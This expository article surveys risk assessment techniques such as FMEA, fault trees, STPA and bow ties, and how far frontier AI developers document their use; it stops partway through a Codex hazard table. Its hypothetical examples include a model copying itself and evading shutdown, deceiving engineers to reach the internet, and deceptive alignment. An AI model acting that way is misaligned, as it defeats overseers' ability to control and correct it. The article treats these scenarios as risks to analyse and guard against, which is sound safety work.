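# Documented use of structured risk assessment techniques at frontier AI developers

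## The techniques and what would show that a company uses them

Structured risk assessment techniques are methods for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Each has a name, a fixed order of steps and a written product, usually a table or a diagram, that another analyst can check for gaps. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) found more than 100 such techniques used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Many are decades old. Aerospace and missile engineers drew fault trees in the 1960s, and the US nuclear regulator published Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues' *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) after the accident at Three Mile Island.

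Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a good deal about the safety of their models, but it is hard to tell from those publications whether they use the risk assessment techniques that other hazardous industries rely on. Readers can tell only if they know what the techniques look like in writing. The five most relevant here are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), bow ties and scenario analysis.

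This section uses one fictional example for all five techniques. A company offers a chat model to the public. A separate program, the misuse filter, reads each request and blocks requests for help building a weapon. Engineers install an update to the filter, but a bug in the update stops the filter from running, and the chat service continues without it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA starts from the individual parts of a system or process. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a paper on the method's use in health care, describes the usual procedure: choose a high-risk process, assemble a team from several disciplines, draw the process as a flowchart, and ask how each step can fail, why, and with what effect. The team scores each failure for severity, probability of occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice.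 The team then multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number.

| Item | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | Stops running after an update | Engineers install a faulty update without a trial run | Weapon requests reach the model unchecked | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 | Try each update on a copy of the service |

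The score of 108 (out of a possible 1,000) is meant only to rank this row against the others, and it does that badly. A row for the filter blocking harmless chemistry homework, with severity 3, occurrence 6 and detection 6, would also score 108. Quality Digest (2020) gives a manufacturing example in which a defect that can kill the customer and one that mildly annoys the customer both score 240. The car industry has replaced the multiplied score with tables of "action priority", which give severity the most weight. AIAG (2019), the American industry body, announced a new handbook with these tables, and VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) describes the same change from the German side.

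An up-to-date FMEA may contain no risk priority number. The scales also vary, and the severity scale on University of Illinois' *FMEA Worksheet* goes up to 49. The technique is identified by its set of columns, filled in row by row for a whole system. A preliminary hazard analysis, which often comes earlier in a project, is a broader and rougher list of major hazards with approximate ratings, made before there is a detailed design to go through.

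The format's weakness is that it covers failures one at a time, while some harms occur only when several failures coincide. For example, a filter that is offline does no harm if the model itself refuses the request.

### Fault trees

A fault tree deals with combinations, and it runs in the opposite direction. The analyst picks one unwanted event, the "top event", and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes beneath it must occur together; an OR gate means that any one is enough. For the broken filter, with made-up probabilities for a single weapon request, the tree looks like this:

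```
User receives weapon instructions (about 0.0012)
└─ AND
   ├─ Model complies with the request (0.02)
   └─ Filter fails to stop it (0.0595)
      └─ OR
         ├─ Filter is offline (0.01)
         └─ Filter misses the request (0.05)
```

For two independent events, the probability that at least one occurs is the sum of their probabilities minus the product, which here is 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.0005 = 0.0595. The AND gate multiplies this by the probability of its other input, giving 0.02 × 0.0595 = 0.00119, or about 12 successes in every 10,000 weapon requests.

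The tree also yields minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. There are two here: the model complies and the filter is offline, or the model complies and the filter misses. The first contributes 0.0002 of the total and the second about 0.0010. Perfecting the update process would therefore remove only about a sixth of the risk, which helps a company decide how much work to put into it.

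This arithmetic assumes that the failures are independent, and they probably are not. A cleverly disguised request may get past both the model and the filter for the same reason. If the filter missed every request that the model would answer, the top event would have a probability of 0.02, about 17 times the calculated figure. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, gives a more extreme example. Three backup components that each fail once in 1,000 times will all fail together once in a billion times if their failures are independent. If 1 percent of the failures have a cause that all three share, the figure rises to one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

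Misuse adds a difficulty that valves and pumps do not have, because attackers learn from failed attempts. If each attempt had a 0.00119 probability of success, a user who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and real attackers do better than that. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about phishing, where an attacker uses what they learned from the first 100 failures on attempt 101.

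Risk analysis does not have to include numbers, however. After calculating a very low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and disliking the result, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986 and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. Stamatelatos and colleagues class the fault tree itself as a qualitative model, which analysts may or may not go on to quantify. A published tree without probabilities would therefore still show that somebody had done the analysis, but only for one top event, since a fault tree leaves out every failure that does not lead to that event, along with any that the analyst thought unrealistic.

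### System-theoretic process analysis

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs sent false touchdown signals as they unfolded. The software responded as designed and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. STPA looks for problems like this by treating safety as a control problem. Controllers, which may be people or programs, send commands to a process and receive feedback from it. An accident follows when a command is wrong for the circumstances or is not carried out properly.

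The analyst first writes down the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. For the chat service, one loss might be that people die in an attack (L-1), and a hazard that can lead to it might be that the service gives weapon instructions to a user (H-1). The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. The engineers instruct a release system, which switches the service to new versions of the filter. The filter allows or blocks requests, and the engineers receive counts of blocked requests as feedback.

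In the third step the analyst takes each command and asks four things about it: could it be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or keep it up too long? One answer for the release system is:

*UCA-1: The release system provides the switch-over command while the new filter version is not running [H-1].*

A sentence describing an unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. The context makes the sentence useful, because switching to a new version is normally fine. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives an example from driving, in which a car's computer shifts the gearbox into Park while the car is moving.

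The last step explains how the unsafe action could come about and lead to harm. The release system might confirm that the update has installed without checking that the filter has started. The designers might have set the chat service to let a message through whenever the filter takes more than two seconds, so that a slow filter would not freeze the conversation. The engineers' dashboard might sound an alarm only when the filter reports an error, which a filter that isn't running cannot do. The update has a bug, but the other three parts behave as their designers intended. This scenario leads to a requirement that the release system not switch over until the new version has blocked a test request.

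STPA produces a list of losses and hazards, a control diagram, a table of unsafe control actions, and scenarios with requirements. Bracketed references link these, so an outsider can trace any requirement back to the loss it is meant to prevent, or notice a command that nobody examined. STPA doesn't produce probabilities. It assumes the worst case, so an unsafe control action such as UCA-1 stays on the list even if the company has a backup filter.

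Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older techniques found and many more, with less time and money. This deserves some caution because Leveson developed the method, and the handbook only refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops for the details. The narrower claim that a list of component failures will miss the two-second rule is easy to accept.

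### Bow ties and scenario analysis

A bow tie puts the barriers at the centre of attention. As Koessler and Schuett describe the procedure, the analyst places one unwanted event in the middle of a page, draws its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and then fills in the controls on each side. Flattened into a table, the filter's bow tie has these strands:

| Cause | Preventive barrier | Event | Recovery barrier | Consequence |
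|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Trial run on a copy of the service | Filter is offline while the chat service runs | Service stops answering when the filter is silent | User obtains weapon instructions |
| Sudden surge of traffic | Spare computing capacity | (same event) | Staff review all requests from the gap | Misuse goes unnoticed |

Fuller versions add whatever could weaken a barrier, such as a deadline that could lead engineers to skip the trial run. The diagram is quick to draw and easy to explain to a board of directors. But it represents cause and effect as simple chains, so it can't easily show causes that reinforce one another.

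Scenario analysis uses one or more stories instead of a diagram. A group picks a few driving forces, combines them into different futures and asks what risks each one holds. Two forces, each with two possible states, give a grid of four futures. For the filter, the forces could be how often the company ships updates and whether would-be attackers share what they learn. In the worst of these futures, the company ships updates daily and members of a forum run a script that tests the filter every minute. The filter fails one Friday evening. Within five minutes the forum's members know, and the users of several hundred accounts send the requests they have been saving. The engineers restore the filter after 40 minutes and find that they have no plan for tracing what got out.

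That story undermines the fault tree's estimate. The 0.01 for an offline filter was an average over all hours, so it means little if the dangerous requests arrive exactly when the filter is down. Koessler and Schuett caution that there is little evidence that scenarios made in this way come true, and the method has no rule for choosing the driving forces. It produces a written set of scenarios and the risks found in each, often with a response plan. This technique is the hardest of the five to recognise from outside, because any company can tell a story about the future. Evidence of an analysis would be several scenarios, an explanation of how they were chosen, and risks identified from each.

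### What capability tests and red teams leave out

AI companies also publish other kinds of safety work that are easy to mistake for these techniques. A capability test (or "evaluation") measures what a model can do. For example, testers might put 500 virology questions to the chat model and report that it answers 80 percent correctly. This result is useful, but the test does not list the ways in which the system can cause harm, and no score, high or low, would lead anyone to find the faulty update.

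Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, describe a capability as a source of risk and a capability score as one input to a risk model. The model's output should be a likelihood and an amount of harm. They found that public attempts at risk estimation, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, consist largely of capability measurements.

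In red teaming, people attack the system and report what worked. A red team might spend two weeks disguising weapon requests and get 5 percent of them past the filter. That result would be a good source for the 0.05 in the fault tree. But the team would almost certainly attack the filter while it was switched on, and its report would cover only the attacks it thought of and had time to try.

Threat models are closer to the five techniques. A threat model sets out who could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI model would contribute. Touzet and colleagues count threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with intentional harm. A threat model that lays out every step and every barrier is close to a bow tie. A loose one might be a single sentence, such as "a person with little training uses the chat model to make a pathogen", and a reader cannot tell from it which other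 routes, if any, the author considered. Threat models also start from an adversary, so they don't cover accidents such as an engineer shipping a faulty update. The public examples that Touzet and colleagues reviewed tend to keep to one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom follow the whole path from hazard to harm.

Testing matters at least as much as these techniques. A hazard analysis of the chat service without test results would be guesswork. Koessler and Schuett, whose paper recommends such techniques to AI companies, say that the techniques are not sufficient for catastrophic risks and that companies also need model evaluations. Most of the techniques were developed for machines whose designers could list the parts and knew how each one worked. AI developers have no such list for the inside of a language model, but they do have one for the filter, the release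 system, the dashboard and the staff, where the older methods fit fairly well.

### Four levels of evidence

Companies document their methods in very different depth, and a four-level scale keeps the cases apart:

1. The company names the technique. A policy contains the words "failure mode and effects analysis" and nothing further about it.
2. The company describes the steps: who fills in the table, on what scales, and at what point before a release.
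3. A worked analysis is public. A reader can find the row for the filter and dispute the 3 for occurrence.
4. Somebody outside the company has checked the analysis against the real system and reported the result.

The scale grades documentation, not quality, so a careless fault tree on a company's website reaches level 3, while an excellent one that the company has not disclosed does not reach level 1. If a company's researchers publish an STPA of one of its products as research, the publication proves that some of the staff know the technique. Separate evidence is needed to show that anyone consulted the analysis before a release.

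A company's terminology can be misleading about which techniques it uses. If a company draws a diagram of an event with its causes, barriers and consequences, that is evidence of a bow tie even if the company never uses the term. A company that announces a "rigorous hazard analysis" but shows no list of hazards has given very little evidence that it did one.

### What silence can show

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a hazard analysis private. The minimal cut sets of a misuse filter would show attackers the shortest ways to defeat it, and a table that gives a known failure a severity score of 9 could be used against the company in a lawsuit. Publication isn't customary in other industries either. VDA QMC says an FMEA team in the car industry should work with people including management, customers and suppliers, but does not mention the public.

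Koessler and Schuett assumed in 2023 that some of the companies already used some of the techniques, and they strongly suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had unpublished risk classifications. These guesses by informed outsiders are not evidence of use, but they show that people who study these companies closely did not assume a company lacked a practice just because it had published nothing about it.

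If a document doesn't mention a technique, what readers can infer depends on the kind of document. They can infer nothing from a short announcement of a new model that doesn't mention fault trees. They can infer more from a safety framework, the policy in which a company explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. If a framework describes the company's methods at length and mentions none of the five techniques, they are probably not central to how the company works, although a team there may still use FMEA. This case should be described as "no public evidence of use". Writing "not used" would require further evidence, such as a statement by the company or a report from an outsider who had seen its internal files.

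## What a 2023 review advised AGI companies to use

In July 2023, Koessler and Schuett published a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI that advised "AGI companies" on which risk assessment techniques to borrow from other industries. They used the term for companies that openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks), and gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. The advice is detailed enough to show what the companies' documents would contain if they had followed it, but it is not evidence that any of them did.

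The review covers only catastrophic risks, which it loosely defines as harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. This narrow scope explains much of what it leaves out.

### From more than 100 techniques to ten

Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists popular risk assessment techniques. They then looked for others in textbooks and agency guidelines and by consulting risk managers. They found more than 100 in total, although most of the popular ones were already in the standard. They added STPA, which was not in the standard, because it can deal with complex interactions.

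The review used four criteria to narrow its list of techniques. It excluded techniques that cover only risks to the business, such as value at risk, which estimates how much money a bank could lose under normal conditions, and techniques that neglect rare and extreme events. It also excluded techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because no employee of an AGI company seemed at the time to have a routine task that could lead to a catastrophe. Finally, it excluded many techniques for assessing hardware reliability, on the assumption that hardware reliability is much less critical for AI catastrophes.

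From the remainder they favoured techniques that can represent interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and help with thinking about the future. They also preferred words to numbers, since catastrophes that have never happened leave no record from which to calculate a probability. They still thought companies should at least attempt the numbers. Ten techniques survived:

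| Technique | What a company would produce | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | A classification of risks and their sources | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Forecasts from experts who answer separately, read one another's reasoning and revise | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrix | A grid that ranks risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Several futures, with the risks in each | Recommended |
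| Fishbone method | A diagram that traces a risk back to its causes, sorted by category | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | A map of how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Bow tie | A diagram of causes, consequences and controls | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | A matrix of how each event would change the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
| STPA | A control diagram and a list of unsafe control actions | Encouraged |
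| Checklists | Standard questions for frequent decisions | Encouraged |

STPA received a low grade largely because it takes a long time to learn and apply. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to start with bow ties and use STPA for complex issues, or to pay a consultancy to do it. They also report that experts still dispute its advantage over older techniques. STPA may find different causes of accidents rather than additional ones, a more modest claim than Leveson and Thomas make in their handbook.

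"Risk assessment at AGI companies" suggests changing the risk matrix before using it to rank catastrophes. A company would add a "global" level above "catastrophic" on the consequence scale and give consequence more weight than likelihood. If nobody can estimate the likelihood, the company could replace it with vulnerability, which depends mainly on whether controls exist and how well they work.

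### Why FMEA and fault trees did not make the list

The review's appendix of rejected techniques includes both FMEA and fault trees. Koessler and Schuett class FMEA as a traditional hardware reliability technique and think it may be too simple for catastrophic risks, which arise from interactions between many events. They add that it overlaps with the fishbone method and the bow tie, which also provide a picture. They reject for much the same reasons the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "no" or "less" to each part of a process. They consider preliminary hazard analysis relatively superficial.

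Their objection to fault trees applies equally to event trees, which start from one event and branch forward according to whether each safeguard works. Both kinds of tree turn causes into yes-or-no events and arrange them in straight chains. Competition between AI companies can form a loop, in which one company releases a model early, a rival shortens its safety testing to catch up, and the rival's release then puts pressure on the first company. A fault tree can include a box labelled "testing was too short", but it can't show the loop or whether testing was too short by a day or by six months.

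This criticism of fault trees is fair, but it also applies to the bow tie, whose left half is a fault tree and whose right half is an event tree. Koessler and Schuett warn that the bow tie is unsuitable for competitive dynamics, but they recommend it because it focuses on controls. They also allow that variations of fault trees and event trees may be very useful. So the exclusion looks more like a judgement about priorities than a finding that the methods don't work on AI.

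The review also names conditions for reconsidering the hardware methods, including AI systems becoming part of critical infrastructure and a company using one AI system to keep a second, dangerous one in check. A chat service that uses an AI model to filter misuse arguably meets the latter condition, if the chat model is dangerous enough to need the filter.

### How a company would use scenario analysis, a bow tie and STPA

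Koessler and Schuett advise companies to base a scenario analysis on driving forces such as the number of competitors, the release of models that anyone can download, and relations between the United States and China. Some scenarios would be set a few months ahead and others several years ahead. If events begin to match a dangerous scenario, the company can treat this as a warning sign.

An emergency version starts from a list of worst cases. A model might leak, escape onto the internet, or show in tests that it understands its own situation unusually well. Staff work out what could follow from each case. For example, a model with that kind of awareness may be more likely to deceive people. Staff then write a response plan. They could do all of this in a series of group discussions. More elaborate versions use expert forecasts or statistics.

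The central event in the main bow tie example is a model copying itself during or just after training. The model might do this because it has access to the training software or spare hardware, or because it persuades a person to give it access. Preventive controls include keeping the computers off any outside network and requiring several people to approve access. If the model copies itself, it might evade the off switch, the staff might not know whether they had found every copy, or nobody might notice. Controls for after the event include software that searches for copies and an incident response plan.

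In a second, more ordinary example, users get around the limits on how many requests they can send, perhaps by opening several accounts or stealing other people's access keys, and use the answers to train their own model. The company can limit requests by internet address to prevent this, and can look for unusual patterns of use and suspend accounts after it happens. Koessler and Schuett point out that researchers had already trained models on another model's outputs, presumably legally, so at least one consequence in this diagram was not speculative.

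The 2023 review proposes using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) before a company trains or fine-tunes a new model, to check whether the company could keep the model under control. The system consists of the model, the training hardware and software, and the people involved. The loss is that the model escapes human control, and the hazards include the model avoiding shutdown, gaining internet access or collaborating with other models. The controllers are engineers, researchers and managers, along with automated mechanisms and other AI systems. They can shut the model down, and they get feedback from capability tests during training.

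The example ends before the most laborious part, which is writing out the unsafe control actions. One of them might read:

*The engineer does not provide the shutdown command while the model is gaining internet access.*

An analyst would then ask how this could happen. The tests might run only once a week, so the engineer learns of the problem six days late. Or the model might deceive the engineer, the kind of cause Koessler and Schuett emphasise. They imagine a researcher who becomes convinced over many conversations that the model is conscious, and who connects it to the internet to free it. A list of component failures would probably not include this scenario.

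The review advises companies to use several of these techniques in any given situation, both before training and before deployment, and to repeat the work as circumstances change. It also warns that analysts who don't know a technique well can create a false sense of security, and that acting on the results may cost more than producing them.

### What the review found about actual use

Koessler and Schuett expected gaps at the companies but assumed that they already used some of the techniques. They thought that companies probably analysed future scenarios for business decisions, and that staff already drew rough causal maps on whiteboards. They offered no documents to support either guess, and their review was not intended as an audit.

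The review cites some evidence of what companies were already doing. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters, who predicted, among other things, that a later launch would reduce competitive pressure. This is similar in purpose to the Delphi technique, but that technique is defined by participants exchanging reasons and revising their answers, and the review doesn't report that the forecasters did so. Researchers at Google DeepMind had also published a 23-author taxonomy of risks from language models.

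Koessler and Schuett could not find any public information on whether the companies had typologies or taxonomies of catastrophic risks. Yet their review reproduces a typology by Google DeepMind researchers that sorts AI accidents by their technical source and their path to an existential catastrophe. These statements are consistent only if a classification that a company's researchers publish is different from one the company uses to assess its models, a distinction that is important for determining documented use.

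To show that experts wanted risk assessments, Koessler and Schuett cited a survey that Schuett had run with other colleagues in spring 2023, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, academia, civil society and elsewhere, 51 replied. Among those who replied, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and none disagreed. According to Koessler and Schuett, 94% agreed that companies should also do so before training.

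This is less informative than it looks, because a majority of respondents supported 49 of the 50 proposed practices, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues also invited people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the sample probably leaned towards people who want more of both. Agreeing that companies should assess risks also doesn't settle how they should do it. When respondents rated enterprise risk management, the standard way of organising risk work across a whole company, 25.5% answered "I don't know", the highest share for any practice. That suggests many AI governance experts were not very familiar with the field the ten techniques come from.

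### The 2025 proposals bring the trees back

Later advice again gave fault trees and event trees a prominent role. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) noted that the companies' safety policies generally did not build on or refer to the risk management literature. They proposed a single procedure centred on risk modelling, rather than a menu of techniques. They recommended following the example of probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power and aviation, which uses event trees to trace how an accident could unfold and fault trees to explain why each safeguard might fail.

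A company would first set a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would then write scenarios in which a model's capability leads to real-world harm, and break each scenario into measurable steps. One step might be that the model helps a criminal group find a flaw in a company's software. Experts would estimate the probability of each step, and the company would use the results to decide how good its safeguards must be.

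Campos and colleagues illustrate the result with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the company must reach a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. To link test scores to risk, they suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete for a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company to rise by 10 percentage points. They admit in a footnote that such links remain difficult to establish with current methods.

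The proposal by Campos and colleagues differs from the 2023 advice in how much it tries to quantify and in the records it asks for. They want the company to record its methods, the experts it consulted and the scenarios it identified, and to share this with "relevant stakeholders". They also want the company to finish most of the work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to cut it short. If a company did all this and published the record, that would count as level 3 evidence.

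In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues went further and adapted the rejected techniques one by one. Five of the six people who wrote the 2025 framework also worked on the December paper, so the two proposals are not independent. But the adaptations are concrete enough to judge on their own merits.

In the FMEA example, the component is the method used to train a model to behave well. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which the model only appears to share its developers' aims. The cause is training that rewards answers that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful actions by the model that nobody asked for. Touzet and colleagues rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. They conclude that the resulting "extreme criticality score" would justify a large investment in further work.

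On the usual 1-to-10 scales, however, the score is not extreme. A severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 10 multiply to 200 out of 1,000, less than the 216 for a fault rated 6 on all three. The conclusion that deceptive alignment deserves attention is sensible, but it comes from the severity rating, not the multiplied score. The occurrence rating is also a guess, because no company has records of how often this failure happens.

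In the fault tree example, the top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The causes are convincing fake media AND a failure of human oversight to detect it, OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters, OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. Under the usual rule that AND takes precedence over OR, targeted delivery would be enough to destabilise the election even without fake media. A more plausible tree would require the fake media, the failure of oversight and either targeted delivery or amplification. This tree would have two minimal cut sets of three events each.

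These are brief illustrations in a table, so it would be unfair to judge them as finished analyses. The error is also some evidence for the method, since anyone who drew the gates would notice it. But even in the corrected tree, "the election is destabilised" must either happen or not, which is what Koessler and Schuett objected to.

The STPA example from Touzet and colleagues works better. The system is a company's process for releasing a language model. In it, an automated policy checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human override is delayed, and an attacker gets instructions for making a pathogen. The company designed the checker, the override and the roles of the people involved, and it can change them.

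### Do component-based methods suit AI systems?

Both sides, Touzet and colleagues included, accept the main difficulty that AI systems do not consist of components that anyone can evaluate independently. Developers fit a model's billions or trillions of values to data rather than designing its inside part by part. Nobody can take the "chemistry" part out of a language model and measure how often it fails, the way an engineer can test a valve before installing it in a reactor.

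Touzet and colleagues defend the trees partly by citing the history of nuclear power. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study combined fault trees and event trees to model accidents systematically. Four years later, equipment failures and human errors compounded at Three Mile Island. Analysts who worked from a fixed list of severe accidents had struggled to predict such a sequence, but Touzet and colleagues say the new methods were well suited to modelling it. So the trees can handle interactions that analysts can write down as combinations of events.

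The comparison is limited because reactor analysts had a list of parts and data on how often those parts failed. For AI, Touzet and colleagues would fill the gap with expert estimates and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. This avoids the assumption of independence that makes simple fault trees misleading, but it doesn't supply the missing data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, notes that researchers dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values to put into them.

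A company could also use the trees without numbers. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does this, according to Touzet and colleagues. Its engineers use fault and event trees to find the routes to a disaster, then have to show by test or measurement that the submarine would withstand it. They don't use probabilities for certification because nobody can verify them. An AI company could use the trees to find such routes today, but showing by test that its model is safe would be harder, since there is no equivalent of a pressure test for a model that might deceive its testers.

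Some critics reject more techniques than Koessler and Schuett did. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers fault trees, event trees, bow ties, HAZOP and FMEA, and concludes that loss of control calls for a different class of methods, including STPA. It argues, among other things, that event trees and bow ties need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Suppose a company lets AI agents approve a few more code changes each month. Every step saves time and causes no trouble, but after two years no employee understands the code well enough to overrule the agents. Nothing broke, so no single event belongs at the center of a bow tie diagram. An STPA might catch the problem earlier, because it includes checking whether the people in charge still get the feedback they need.

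Supporters of FMEA have responded by adding rows to its table. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an "AI-FMEA" that covers data, models, tools, human and organisational processes, attackers and governance. Many of its entries are mundane, such as timeouts, a changed data format, or unclear rules about whom to tell when something goes wrong. These are real ways for a safeguard to fail, and a table is a good way to go through them. It is much less clear what an analyst would write in the row for "emergent collective behavior" among groups of AI agents, because nobody may know what behaviour their interaction will produce until it happens.

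*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to apply STPA to systems that use machine learning. It found that existing versions did not adequately cover hazards from the data and the development process, or look inside the model for causes. The researchers built an extended version and tried it on an automatic emergency brake for cars, which has one job, whereas a general-purpose model has an open-ended list of uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that such complexity can strain methods developed for bounded, predictable systems. It also notes that many AI safeguards are too new to have a track record, so an analyst who puts every barrier in the right place on a bow-tie diagram may still not know how strong the barriers are.

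The disagreement becomes smaller once it is clear which part of the system an analyst is examining. A company that used all ten techniques on the 2023 list might find the faulty filter update. Somebody might think of "filter is offline" while drawing a bow tie, and an STPA of the release system would probably identify the problem. But the company might save STPA for more complex issues, as the review advises, and none of the simpler techniques on the list requires an engineer to ask how each safeguard could fail, as FMEA does. Leaving FMEA out therefore seems right for competition between companies and gradual loss of control, but wrong for the filters, access controls and monitoring software meant to keep a dangerous model in check.

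An obvious response is to combine the methods, as some researchers had already done. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) and *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) both examine FMEA and STPA together in machine learning development. But Ziosi and colleagues say established risk management and hazard analysis have had comparatively limited application to frontier AI, so there is little experience to show which combination works best.

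A company that publishes no FMEA can cite the 2023 review, which advised against making it a priority. It would have more trouble explaining why it published no risk classification or written scenarios of how the model could lead to harm, because the review and the 2025 framework both call for them.

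## OpenAI's hazard analysis of its Codex model

OpenAI published part of a hazard analysis of Codex a year before Koessler and Schuett gave their advice. Codex was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. It wrote short programs from descriptions in plain English. The analysis assumed that people would use Codex through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model, or through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for far more capable coding agents.

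*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin et al., 2022) describes the method and includes a sample of the results. OpenAI posted the paper on its website on 25 July 2022. Heidy Khlaaf, the first author, specialises in safety-critical software for systems such as drones and nuclear power plants, which probably explains why the paper contains a risk matrix.

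*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, already included a section of findings from the hazard analysis, in prose and without ratings. All five people who wrote the 2022 paper had also co-written the 2021 paper.

### Why a preliminary analysis

Khlaaf and colleagues call their approach "reminiscent of a preliminary System Hazard Analysis". Koessler and Schuett list it as a preliminary hazard analysis, the technique they found relatively superficial. The paper doesn't weigh this choice against FMEA or fault trees. The reason it gives is coverage, since a broad first pass can take in very different sources of hazard. Khlaaf and colleagues name six:

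- what people build with the model
- alignment, meaning whether the model does what its user intends
- the design and documentation of the product
- law and regulation
- defence and security
- effects on the economy and the environment

The resulting list of hazards is broad. It includes the possibilities that a foreign product made with Codex would fall under US export controls and that programmers would stop checking their own work, which the paper calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

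OpenAI probably also chose a preliminary analysis because it can begin with less knowledge of hazards and failure modes than an FMEA can. Khlaaf and colleagues say that both are often poorly understood for machine learning models, which makes any hazard analysis difficult.

### Defining harm for a model with many uses

Khlaaf and colleagues found the usual industrial definitions of severity too narrow for Codex. Engineers know roughly what a car brake accident would look like, but Codex could help write a game, a hospital database or a program that screens job applicants. The researchers therefore wrote their own list of four losses, which they also intended for other language models.

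The first is direct harm, which covers physical and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, denial of important services, violations of human rights and the erosion of democratic structures. The second is incitement, manipulation or radicalisation, where the model's output is a significant cause of somebody harming others or themselves. The third is discriminatory harm. The fourth is "consequential error", where people or institutions make bad judgements that affect somebody's quality of life. This excludes trivial errors, such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

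The paper resembles STPA only in starting from a list of losses. It has no control diagram or table of unsafe control actions.

Each hazard then gets a severity from 1 to 4 and a likelihood from A to E. Severity 1 includes death and permanent total disability. Severity 2 includes harm that could put several people in hospital and consequential errors that affect many people. Severity 3 covers injuries or errors that affect a few people, and severity 4 covers those that do no lasting harm. The likelihood categories come from a US Department of Defense safety standard. Analysts usually multiply probability by severity, but Khlaaf and colleagues say that the numbers for this were not always available for such a new kind of system. They combined the categories in a matrix instead:

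| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Review |
| 2: Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Review |
| 3: Major | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Review | Review |
| 4: Minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

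"Stop" means the company should halt operations and fix the problem immediately. "Review" means the risk is acceptable once management has looked at it.

The severity scale defines "catastrophic" too broadly. The definition includes direct harm alongside death, and the paper's first example of direct harm is abusive text that causes someone to suffer. Read literally, this means that a single cruel message has severity 1, and that OpenAI must stop operations if such messages appear even occasionally. That can't be the intended meaning, but analysts using the scale would first have to agree on a narrower definition, which the paper doesn't supply.

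### Three hazards, from rating to control

The published table has three rows, which the paper describes as a simplified sample. In paraphrase, they are:

| Hazard | What could trigger it | First rating | Controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gain a state's ability to build safety-critical systems, such as weapons | Somebody describes an aerospace or weapons system in general terms, and Codex writes working parts of it | 1E | Limits on the number of requests; limits on generating helper functions | 3E |
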